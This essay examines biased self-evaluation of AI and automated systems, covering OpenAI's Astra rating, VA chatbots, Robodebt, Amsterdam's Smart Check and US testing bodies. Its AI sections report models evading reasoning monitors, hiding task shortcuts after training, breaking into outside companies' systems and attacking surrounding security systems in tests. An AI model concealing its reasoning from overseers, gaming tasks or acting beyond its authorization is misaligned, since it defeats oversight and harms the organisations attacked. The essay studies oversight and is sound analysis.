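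Outside tests later supported the rating. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Astra and its successor on a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no deliberate way in. Both models broke in. An unaided attack on a well-protected network is close to what OpenAI's rules describe as Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports a record of 12 out of 12 for the newer model.

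The network had no defenders, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the models a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, is slightly more restrained. Astra solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for the previous model, but none in the hardest class. Together, the outside tests make it very unlikely that OpenAI invented or greatly inflated the danger.

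### Does a danger rating advertise the model?

OpenAI's rating could help sell its model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems must be very good at programming, and customers pay for that. This makes the rating less clearly a statement against the company's own interest, which people tend to trust more, even though few companies want to call their product a critical risk.

Writing about an earlier generation of models, Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that findings that a model could be dangerous benefit developers, because a risk in cybersecurity or biology implies ability in the same field. Developers can also choose which results to feature. The coverage of Astra fits his description. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) introduced Astra in one sentence as the company's most capable widely released model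 and the first to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, opens with the same two claims.

Advertising doesn't fully explain what OpenAI did. It could have published the test scores without giving the model a rating that obliged it to add safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules, and limited access to the strongest hacking abilities. (It also stopped some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.) Outside testers were going to examine the model anyway and might have exposed a false "High" within months, so OpenAI, like the loan officers who expected a successor, had a selfish reason to be accurate.

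The rating therefore appears to be right, but it is weak evidence of how candid OpenAI is when candour has no commercial benefit. Better evidence would be the company reporting findings that no customer would find attractive, and it did report one at launch. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to catch misbehaviour. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

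OpenAI's reassuring claims deserve more suspicion than its alarming ones. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it launched Astra two days later, on 3 September. Its stake in releasing Astra would be expected to make it more lenient in judging those safeguards. The British institute's December tests can't confirm that the safeguards were good enough, because the testers had switched them off.

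OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best stays within what people have authorized. In one test, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving a very hard task, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. Still, outsiders had confirmed OpenAI's claim about Astra's capabilities and found evidence against its claim about safety, though two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

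In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, misbehaviour that the monitors missed could account for some of that drop. But OpenAI found evasion mainly when it had asked for it, so most of the improvement may well be real.

### Google's training error

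Google's disclosure of October 2026 is harder to explain as advertising. The company said that in one training run it had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but had accidentally also penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then took more of its shortcuts without mentioning them, so anyone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the training had worked.

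Google's admission that it had mistakenly trained a model to be less open gives customers no reason to buy the model. Google did use the episode to support its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and the admission may also have earned it some goodwill among safety researchers. These benefits are modest, and outsiders had little chance of finding the error, so the admission is better evidence of candour than the Critical rating is. However, the error concerned a training method, and reporting it didn't require Google to withdraw a product.

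### Why AI laboratories are a special case

The insurance manager's employer could scrap the assistant and still sell insurance. An AI laboratory that judged its best model too dangerous would be holding back the product it exists to make, and the same few people would have several kinds of stake in that judgment.

When an AI developer's staff assess a model they built, a bad verdict reflects on their own work. They also use the model all day, which gives them plenty of evidence about how it fails, but a pause can take away their tools. When OpenAI stopped the internal uses of Astra that fell short of its new security rules, staff who relied on those uses presumably had to work another way.

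Laboratories also often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a safety evaluator holds shares worth $2 million. A delay would reduce their value by 1%, or $20,000, and a disaster after launch would halve it, costing her $1 million. If the delay would certainly prevent the disaster, she can expect to gain financially from recommending it only when the chance of disaster is above 2% (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000). These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because the share price reflects what a disaster would cost the company, while most of the harm might fall on other people. In this example, a 1.5% chance of a serious cyberattack would alarm the public, but she could still expect to lose money by recommending a delay.

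Belief in a mission is harder to measure. OpenAI's notice of 7 August ends with a promise to deploy such models "for the benefit of all humanity." Someone who believes that may think a delay harms the people the model would have helped, and so accept with a clear conscience risks that she would never accept for money. The same belief can make another employee more careful, because a disaster would betray the mission. The cases above don't establish which effect is stronger.

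These stakes also weaken a standard remedy, which is to move a laboratory's evaluators into a separate department. They would get a different manager but keep their shares, tools and hopes for the company.

### Which cases become public

When a review finds a fault and the company fixes it before launch, reporters have little to write about. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 internal evaluations, of which 900 are sound and 100 are too lenient. If the press reports ten of the lenient ones and one of the sound ones, about 91% of the evaluations the public knows about are too lenient, compared with 10% of all evaluations.

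The bias also runs the other way, because outsiders may never notice a lenient evaluation if the system's harm is rare or hidden. Watson's problems became public because someone gave STAT the slides, and Bard's because employees talked to Bloomberg. People who leak usually think their employer was wrong, and colleagues who found the decision reasonable have less reason to call a journalist.

The companies also choose which of their own failures to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its records and reported that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these events only because the companies chose to reveal them.

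That is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not count on the break-in staying secret. Nobody had detected Anthropic's incidents when they happened, and the company could probably have kept quiet for longer. But it disclosed them just after a rival had made its own disclosure, when another would attract less blame.

To learn how often internal evaluations are too lenient, a researcher would need a company's complete list of launch reviews, including those for cancelled products. She could then draw a random sample and compare each verdict with how the system later behaved.

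## What happened when governments assessed their own AI?

Governments are easier to study than companies in one respect, because inspectors general and commissions of inquiry can demand files and interview staff, and they often publish their findings even when these embarrass the people in charge.

### Chatbots for veterans' doctors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It gave its staff two general-purpose chatbots they could use with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians used them for tasks such as drafting medical notes and summarizing patients' care.

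Two small teams led the work: the health service's three-person National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team in the department's technology office. They gave training sessions, wrote tip sheets and hosted online forums, the busiest of which had 10,997 active users in 90 days. Promoting AI was part of their job, so their members were much like appointed AI champions.

The VA also has a National Center for Patient Safety. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an internal watchdog that runs none of the programmes it inspects, found that the AI teams had not coordinated with the centre when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use. It thought this urgent enough to publish a warning in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) before finishing its review. The centre's AI lead told inspectors about one meeting with the office above the AI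 institute, and about attempts to make contact that never led to a joint group.

VA OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. The VA had not classified either chatbot as high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the answers. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

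The VA had treated a similar tool differently. Ambient AI Scribe, which it was still piloting, listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. The department classed it as high-impact, so it got testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared for use with the chatbots. They counted 79 as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes, the same task the scribe does.

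The VA's classification has some merit. People use a general chatbot for emails as well as medical notes, and a doctor who checks a draft may not be relying on it as a principal basis for treatment. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, and judged that this use wasn't high-impact. But they used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and checked the output against the transcripts. The VA did not evaluate the prompts its clinicians were sharing. Doctors can also check the scribe's drafts, so human review can't explain why only one of the tools got the safeguards.

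VA OIG did not identify any patient harmed by the chatbots. Its inspectors searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. That is weak reassurance, because the system had no category for AI, and staff might file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the chatbot. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the Defense Department agency that shares the system had made no formal decision. The VA also had no way to identify which medical records AI had helped write.

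The inspectors learned something about why the leaders chose light oversight. One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." VA OIG concluded that the emphasis on removing barriers to innovation had influenced oversight decisions, and noted that this emphasis came from White House policy. The documents show that the people spreading the tools worked largely without the people responsible for patient safety, but they don't establish anyone's private motive. The leaders may have wanted credit for the chatbots, or may simply have followed instructions.

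The January warning had some effect. The VA gave the patient safety centre a place on a subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add AI errors to the reporting system. In June the inspectors made three recommendations:

- define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed and who oversees them
- evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to them
- build AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them

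The official in charge of the health service accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and the other two outright, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. VA OIG listed all three as open when it published them. The National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team will co-chair a working group that writes the new guidance with help from the assessment subcommittee. Patient safety staff now have a say, but the two teams that promoted the chatbots will lead in deciding how much testing the chatbots need.

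### What American agencies have to do

The federal rules come from M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum by Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum requires every agency to have a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals." That officer must promote AI adoption, but must also set up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, oversee compliance with the risk rules and arrange for independent review.

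An agency must test a high-impact use and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. Someone in the agency "who has not been involved in the development" must review the assessment. This excludes the programmers, but it could allow a colleague who urged the agency to buy the tool, or one who works for the chief AI officer. The United Nations norms described earlier are stricter because they also bar people who set the policy or managed the project. Under the memorandum, the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but the memorandum doesn't give the reviewer a veto.

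The memorandum also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose whoever is accountable for the outcome of the AI's mission. There is a good case for choosing that official, who understands what the tool is for and will have to answer for a failure, but who would also get the credit for a success. Canada has much the same arrangement, with the official responsible for a programme completing the assessment.

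Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact use, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer has to state in writing that meeting the requirement would make people less safe overall, threaten their rights, or unacceptably hinder critical operations. Each waiver needs a new certification every year, a report to the budget office within 30 days and, in most cases, a public summary. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the waiver process dates from the Biden administration, so it predates the instruction to speed up adoption.

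The rules also give other officials some influence by requiring large agencies to have an AI governance board that includes people responsible for privacy, civil rights and legal advice. The agency's second-in-command chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair.

#### Who decides what counts as high-impact

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. Two months later, its inspectors were still questioning why the VA hadn't classified the chatbots as high-impact. An agency can follow every rule for the uses it lists as high-impact and still leave out one that belongs there.

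The Energy Department also decided that two uses at a national laboratory, including Copilot for Microsoft 365, were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant that edits emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But each one ended the agency's obligation to apply the safeguards to that use.

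The Energy Department's chief AI officer had also waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it's unclear why it needed a waiver. Most agencies reported no waivers, and FedScoop found that agencies reclassified tools more often than they issued waivers, which would make sense if reclassifying a tool is easier to justify.

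Hiring is another example. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening and hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. But Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the government's personnel office said in August that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. Both positions can be consistent if a person makes the real decision, but it is hard to tell without watching them work whether they do or mostly accept the software's ranking.

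M-25-21 appears to remain in force. The White House still listed it among its budget memoranda in summer 2026, with no replacement, and the Department of Homeland Security's latest AI directive follows parts of it. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported in October that this directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule with an "off switch" isn't really a rule.

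The directive says waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting conditions should still apply to high-impact uses. Bowman's complaint is about the department's own bans, which could be lifted without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Wilkinson reports no case of the officer using the power.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, only a simple calculation that computers repeated on a huge scale. It is still relevant because a Royal Commission with the power to compel evidence spent months finding out who had known what. In its 2023 report, the commission examined individual responsibility in much more depth than the VA's inspectors did.

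The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so it looks as if she hid income while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, the government told her to repay the money.

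In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way would not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments and had proposed the scheme, knew of the objection. Early in 2015 it told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet said no new legislation was necessary and didn't make the use of averaging clear.

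The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he hadn't asked the obvious question of why the legal advice had changed. He rejected that finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In the commission's view, she knew Morrison wanted the scheme and that the scheme couldn't deliver the promised savings without averaging.

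More warnings came after the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who could see the errors in individual cases, wrote to Campbell about them in early 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the question didn't reach a higher body whose decisions would have been public. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

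The government's outside checks didn't work either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in 2017, but the commission found that the departments had misled his office about the scheme's legal position. The Department of Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme but never received a final report. Neither reviewer was part of the team that ran Robodebt, but the Ombudsman relied on the departments for information and PwC for its fee.

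The scheme ended in November 2019, after legal challenges forced the government to get an opinion from its Solicitor-General. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Families told the commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Several things kept Robodebt going after the first warnings. The government had already counted the savings in its budget, so abandoning the scheme would have left a gap that someone had to explain. After the first letters, stopping also meant admitting that earlier debts were unlawful, which became more expensive every month. The officials who received the warnings mostly worked for people who wanted the scheme to continue. Some people may have sincerely believed it was legal, since it resembled an older practice of averaging in some cases. But the findings about Campbell and the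 cabinet proposal concern people withholding what they knew, as the loan officers did.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam also tried to use software to catch welfare errors but stopped after its own pilot. The software, Smart Check, was a machine learning model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* got access to the city's work and published a detailed account in June 2025.

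The city had taken unusual care. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. When the developers found that it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, they reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank in their tests. The city also consulted the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project, partly because it thought the city was treating welfare applicants as suspects.

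In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on roughly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias came back in a different direction, as it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The model was also no better than the caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city politician responsible for welfare, had backed the experiment but ended it that November. The city had spent about half a million euros.

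People with a stake in a system don't always judge it favourably. City staff had worked on Smart Check for years, and Groot Wassink had defended it against critics whose good opinion he valued, yet they reached an unfavourable verdict.

#### Why Amsterdam could stop

The pilot measured the fairness and accuracy that the city had promised, using cases the model hadn't seen. Both results were poor, so it was hard to argue that the model was working. Robodebt's officials had plenty of figures too, but these were counts of letters, debts and savings, which could all look good even when the debts were wrong.

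There was also little to lose by stopping. The caseworkers who did the job before the pilot were still there, and nobody had put future savings from Smart Check in the national budget. Half a million euros was a lot for an experiment, but a scandal would have done far more damage. Dutch politicians had a recent one in mind. The government had resigned in 2021 because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Groot Wassink could therefore expect some credit for caution if he stopped, and serious damage if he went ahead and the problem came out. By the simple rule for reporting bad news, he had every reason to admit it.

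The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Amsterdam was testing a model on a few applications, while Australia was defending a national policy. The Dutch team also had a less awkward finding to report, that its software didn't work well enough, whereas the Australian officials had to say that the government might be breaking the law. A pilot that measured only the money recovered probably wouldn't have stopped Robodebt.

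Ending Smart Check didn't remove bias from Amsterdam's welfare decisions either. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and people can be biased too. The city's pilot supports the decision not to adopt this model, but it doesn't show that caseworkers choose fairly.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Governments faced a similar problem with weapons long before they bought AI. An army that has spent ten years developing a gun wants to put it into service, yet the American armed forces largely judged for themselves whether their new weapons were ready. In 1970 a presidential panel called for more independent testing. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons under realistic combat conditions.

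The law gave the office considerable independence from the people developing the weapons. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, with nobody in between who can review or approve the findings, and also reports to Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has stated whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director can't forbid production, but a defence secretary who goes ahead despite a bad report knows that Congress has read it too.

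One early case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis that the US Army had supported through years of trouble. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled it in 1985 after realistic tests, although the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The case shows that an organization can abandon a project it has spent heavily on when someone outside the project reports to a person with the power to stop it. It doesn't prove that the independent testing office made the difference, since the gun's failures were well known by then.

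In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed forces have their own testing organizations, so one can reasonably argue that a central office repeats some of their work. A late demand for another test can also keep a useful weapon from soldiers who need it.

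Critics replied that the smaller office couldn't do its job. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that it might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. The services' own testers are separate from the developers, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon. People who follow military AI also worried about the timing, because the armed forces were buying more systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from a few tests.

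The disagreement arises partly because the Pentagon can count the salaries and weeks that a test takes, but nobody can say in advance how many faulty weapons a smaller office will miss. Congress could check how much of the office's work was redundant by comparing the faults the office found in past programmes with those the services had already reported. The reasons Hegseth gave publicly did not include such a comparison.

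### Who does the US AI testing centre answer to?

The American government also has a small unit in the Commerce Department that tests companies' AI models for dangerous abilities and other risks. It doesn't build the models it tests. The unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name changed around the time of an order, announced by the White House in September, in which the president replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence."

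In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

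This puts the testers closer to people with a policy to promote. Kratsios holds one of the posts through which the White House drew up M-25-21, the memorandum telling agencies to speed up their use of AI. In October the president also assigned his new AI "czar," Jay Clayton, to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous could be awkward for that effort. It could also be information these officials need, since a model that helps attackers break into networks is a problem for the national cyber director.

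The Associated Press followed up on 8 November with *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicize the centre's judgements, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

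An informal reporting line is harder to assess than a formal one. When the Pentagon's testing director reports to the defence secretary, the law specifies who receives the findings and who may not change them first. If a White House official asks for an early look at a result, there may be no record of whether he asked for anything else. In the UN study, reports were more favourable when the units running a project commissioned them, which suggests that it matters who commissions and comments on an evaluation. But those units were evaluating their own work, which the White House isn't doing when the centre tests a company's model.

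There is no public evidence that anyone has changed any of the centre's findings. The centre had other problems that could weaken its work, including turnover among its directors. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress were already asking why it had stopped. This was after the invitation to the two White House officials but before the reported transfer, so the timing doesn't settle whether the White House was involved. Without new publications, outsiders can't compare the centre's verdicts from before and after the change.

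## Which arrangements reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

The insurance company could deal with its manager's stake by keeping her out of the evaluation. It would then lose the person who knows which requests make the assistant fail, where its records are, and which clerk to ask about a strange letter. It might also find it harder to act on the results. If a consultant finds wrong deadlines, the manager is still the one who has to rewrite the instructions, retrain the clerks and press the supplier for a repair.

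Evaluators who can't get the records may be unable to evaluate a system at all. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Michigan's auditor general to audit the state's automated unemployment insurance system. The agency that ran the system depended on an outside developer for its data, and it failed to give the auditors credible, complete and timely figures. Unlike the insurance manager, the auditors were independent, but they lacked her access to the records.

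People with the best access to a system often have the largest stake in how it is judged. Waymo, for example, supplied its own mileage data and had the most to gain from a favourable comparison with human drivers. Lin and colleagues would let operators take part in the evaluation if they disclose their definitions, data and assumptions, and would have outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

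Outsiders can also take part in an evaluation without controlling much of it. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use this case to separate contributing to a test from having authority over it. They also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The finding is still a useful warning to a company that invites an outsider to comment on the company's test results and calls this an independent evaluation.

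### Having someone else grade the choice

One compromise is to let the champion supply information while someone who didn't choose the system grades it. In 1987, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross similarly advised managers to replace the original decision makers partway through a project, or to assign the first decision and the later ones to different people.

Most of the research behind that advice used students. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested it on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, whose management helped write the scenario. Each participant played a general manager whose division had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a $1 million sale. The customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of getting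 the whole $100,000 back. Stopping would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

Half the participants read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied the feedback. Some participants read that whoever approved the money had shown good judgement, and others read that the judgement had been poor and the result could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to continue.

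| Who had approved the spending | Feedback: good judgement | Feedback: poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Replacing the decision maker would have helped only where the firm's feedback had been reassuring. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of the participants responsible for the original decision continued, compared with 45% of the others, a trivial difference. Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep its original decision makers and tell them bluntly that the results are bad.

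That advice would be risky in a safety evaluation. Everybody in the experiment received the same accurate account of the failing sale, so nobody could hide anything. A champion often supplies the account herself, and the evidence from the Argentine loan officers suggests that she will delay bad news if reporting it damages her career. Blunt criticism may help people abandon a project once the facts are known, but it may also discourage them from reporting those facts. The participants also only imagined having approved the money, which is a much weaker commitment than a year of advocacy.

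*Banking on Commitment* (Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley, 2002) describes a real bank that tried something closer to Staw and Ross's advice. When a borrower's risk rating became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to someone else. These measures could reduce escalation on the loans they reached, but the prospect of them had the unintended effect of making lending officers reluctant to give a rating that would trigger them.

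An AI policy can have the same flaw. Suppose the insurer sends the assistant to an outside reviewer only when the manager classes an error as serious. She then has a reason to call errors minor, if only to avoid the disruption of a review. The Canadian questionnaire has this weakness too, because the official's answers determine how much review follows. A review on a fixed date would not depend on the manager's classification, though it would sometimes waste a reviewer's time on a system that is working well.

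It also matters who takes over the grading. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky found that people put more money into someone else's failing decision when they felt psychologically connected to that person. The insurance manager's deputy, whom she trained and who helped with the demonstrations, would be a poor choice of grader even though he never signed the contract. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's mixed results on changing the person responsible are another reason not to expect much from the change alone. The hiring experiments described earlier give more support for separating the roles, but people who had been overruled judged harshly, which is a reason to pick a grader who took neither side.

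### Moving champions on

Rotation separates the roles of champion and grader by time. The loan officers in Argentina became more candid as a handover approached, because a successor could expose them. *Costs of Job Rotation* shows when rotation can do harm.

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri studied crop loans at a government-owned Indian bank that transferred its loan officers after about three years in a branch. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so an officer had to judge whether a borrower was honest and whether relatives would help after a bad harvest. Each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, so an officer near the end of her posting knew that someone else would be in charge by then.

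Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. *Costs of Job Rotation* attributes this to officers taking less care over loans they didn't expect to collect. Loans made by officers who were due to move but stayed also did worse. In those cases no newcomer had to learn about the borrowers and no relationship was broken, so the expectation of leaving seems to have been enough to make the loans worse.

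Near the end of a posting, the same officers became less likely to lend to someone who had defaulted before. A past default was in the bank's records, where a successor could find and report it.

If the insurer changes the manager responsible for the assistant every two years, the outgoing manager will have a reason to correct whatever her successor can look up, but less reason to worry about decisions whose effects appear later and can't be traced to her. Suppose she lets the assistant write appeal letters in November and moves to another department in December. If complaints arrive in April, she can blame her successor's supervision, and he can blame her decision. A dated record of who approved the change, and on what evidence, would make it harder to shift the blame. So would a rule that the successor must approve any expansion of the assistant's work in her last few months. Neither remedy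 comes from the bank study, but both would let the successor check her judgement.

An organization also loses knowledge when it rotates owners. A new owner has to learn which requests make the assistant fail, and clerks may have to repeat explanations they gave the previous owner. Learning didn't seem to explain the Indian defaults, but an AI system that changes every few months may be harder to take over than a branch's loans.

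### Setting the pass mark before the results

An organization that has to keep its champion as a grader can still limit how far she can reinterpret the results. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways to reduce people's commitment to a failing choice. They had students act as managers at a brewing company, choose a product to support, and then learn that it was doing badly. Students invested less in the failing product if they had first set a minimum target that would force a change of policy if the product missed it. They also invested less if they were judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out.

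Making failure less threatening also reduced the bias, but the engineering firm's staff showed the opposite. The two experiments reduced the threat in different ways, and praising a person's earlier judgement may imply that the project is still sound. An organization could tell the manager that reporting a fault won't count against her, without praising her decision to buy the assistant.

The experiment measured how much money students invested, not how honestly they graded a product. But agreeing on a target in advance should also restrict graders, because they can no longer choose a pass mark that fits the result. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, methods and required evidence before they begin, and explain any later change. Evaluators can still re-examine an unexpected result, as long as the report separates planned tests from later exploration.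 Kalkar and colleagues would also allow a verdict of insufficient evidence. Without that option, a company that withholds records could still receive a pass.

For the insurer, a plan could specify that someone will check 300 randomly chosen letters each month and that the company will pause the assistant if two or more contain a wrong deadline. How well this works depends on the true error rate:

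**P(pause) = 1 − (1 − p)^300 − 300p(1 − p)^299**

The two subtracted terms are the chances of finding no errors and exactly one error. The rule pauses the assistant in about 80% of months if 1% of letters have a wrong deadline, and in about 4% of months if only 0.1% do.

Because the company applies the rule every month, a 4% monthly chance of a pause becomes about a 36% chance of at least one pause over a year (1 − 0.963^12) for an assistant with the lower error rate. If a 0.1% error rate is acceptable to the insurer, that pause is a false alarm, and the clerks will have to write letters by hand while someone investigates. Checking only 100 letters would reduce the work and the false alarms, but the rule would then catch a 1% error rate in only about 26% of months.

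A stopping rule can also be wrong because people write it before they understand the system. The insurer may discover that wrong deadlines are harmless when too early but disastrous when too late. It should be able to change the rule, but somebody other than the champion should approve the change, and the report should still include the old result.

### Challenge from inside the organization

Banks faced a similar problem earlier with the mathematical models they use to set prices and estimate losses, because the people who build or use a model may not want to hear that it is wrong. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

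The guidance tied effective challenge to incentives, competence and influence. Challengers need enough distance from the model to criticize it, enough knowledge to be right, and enough standing for others to act on what they find. Under the guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be its developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers and users could still do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically.

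That last allowance would let the insurance manager run tests and explain failures without deciding what they mean. The condition about influence is easier to neglect. OpenAI's testers noticed something off about the GPT-4o update, and Google's reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready, but neither group could stop the launches.

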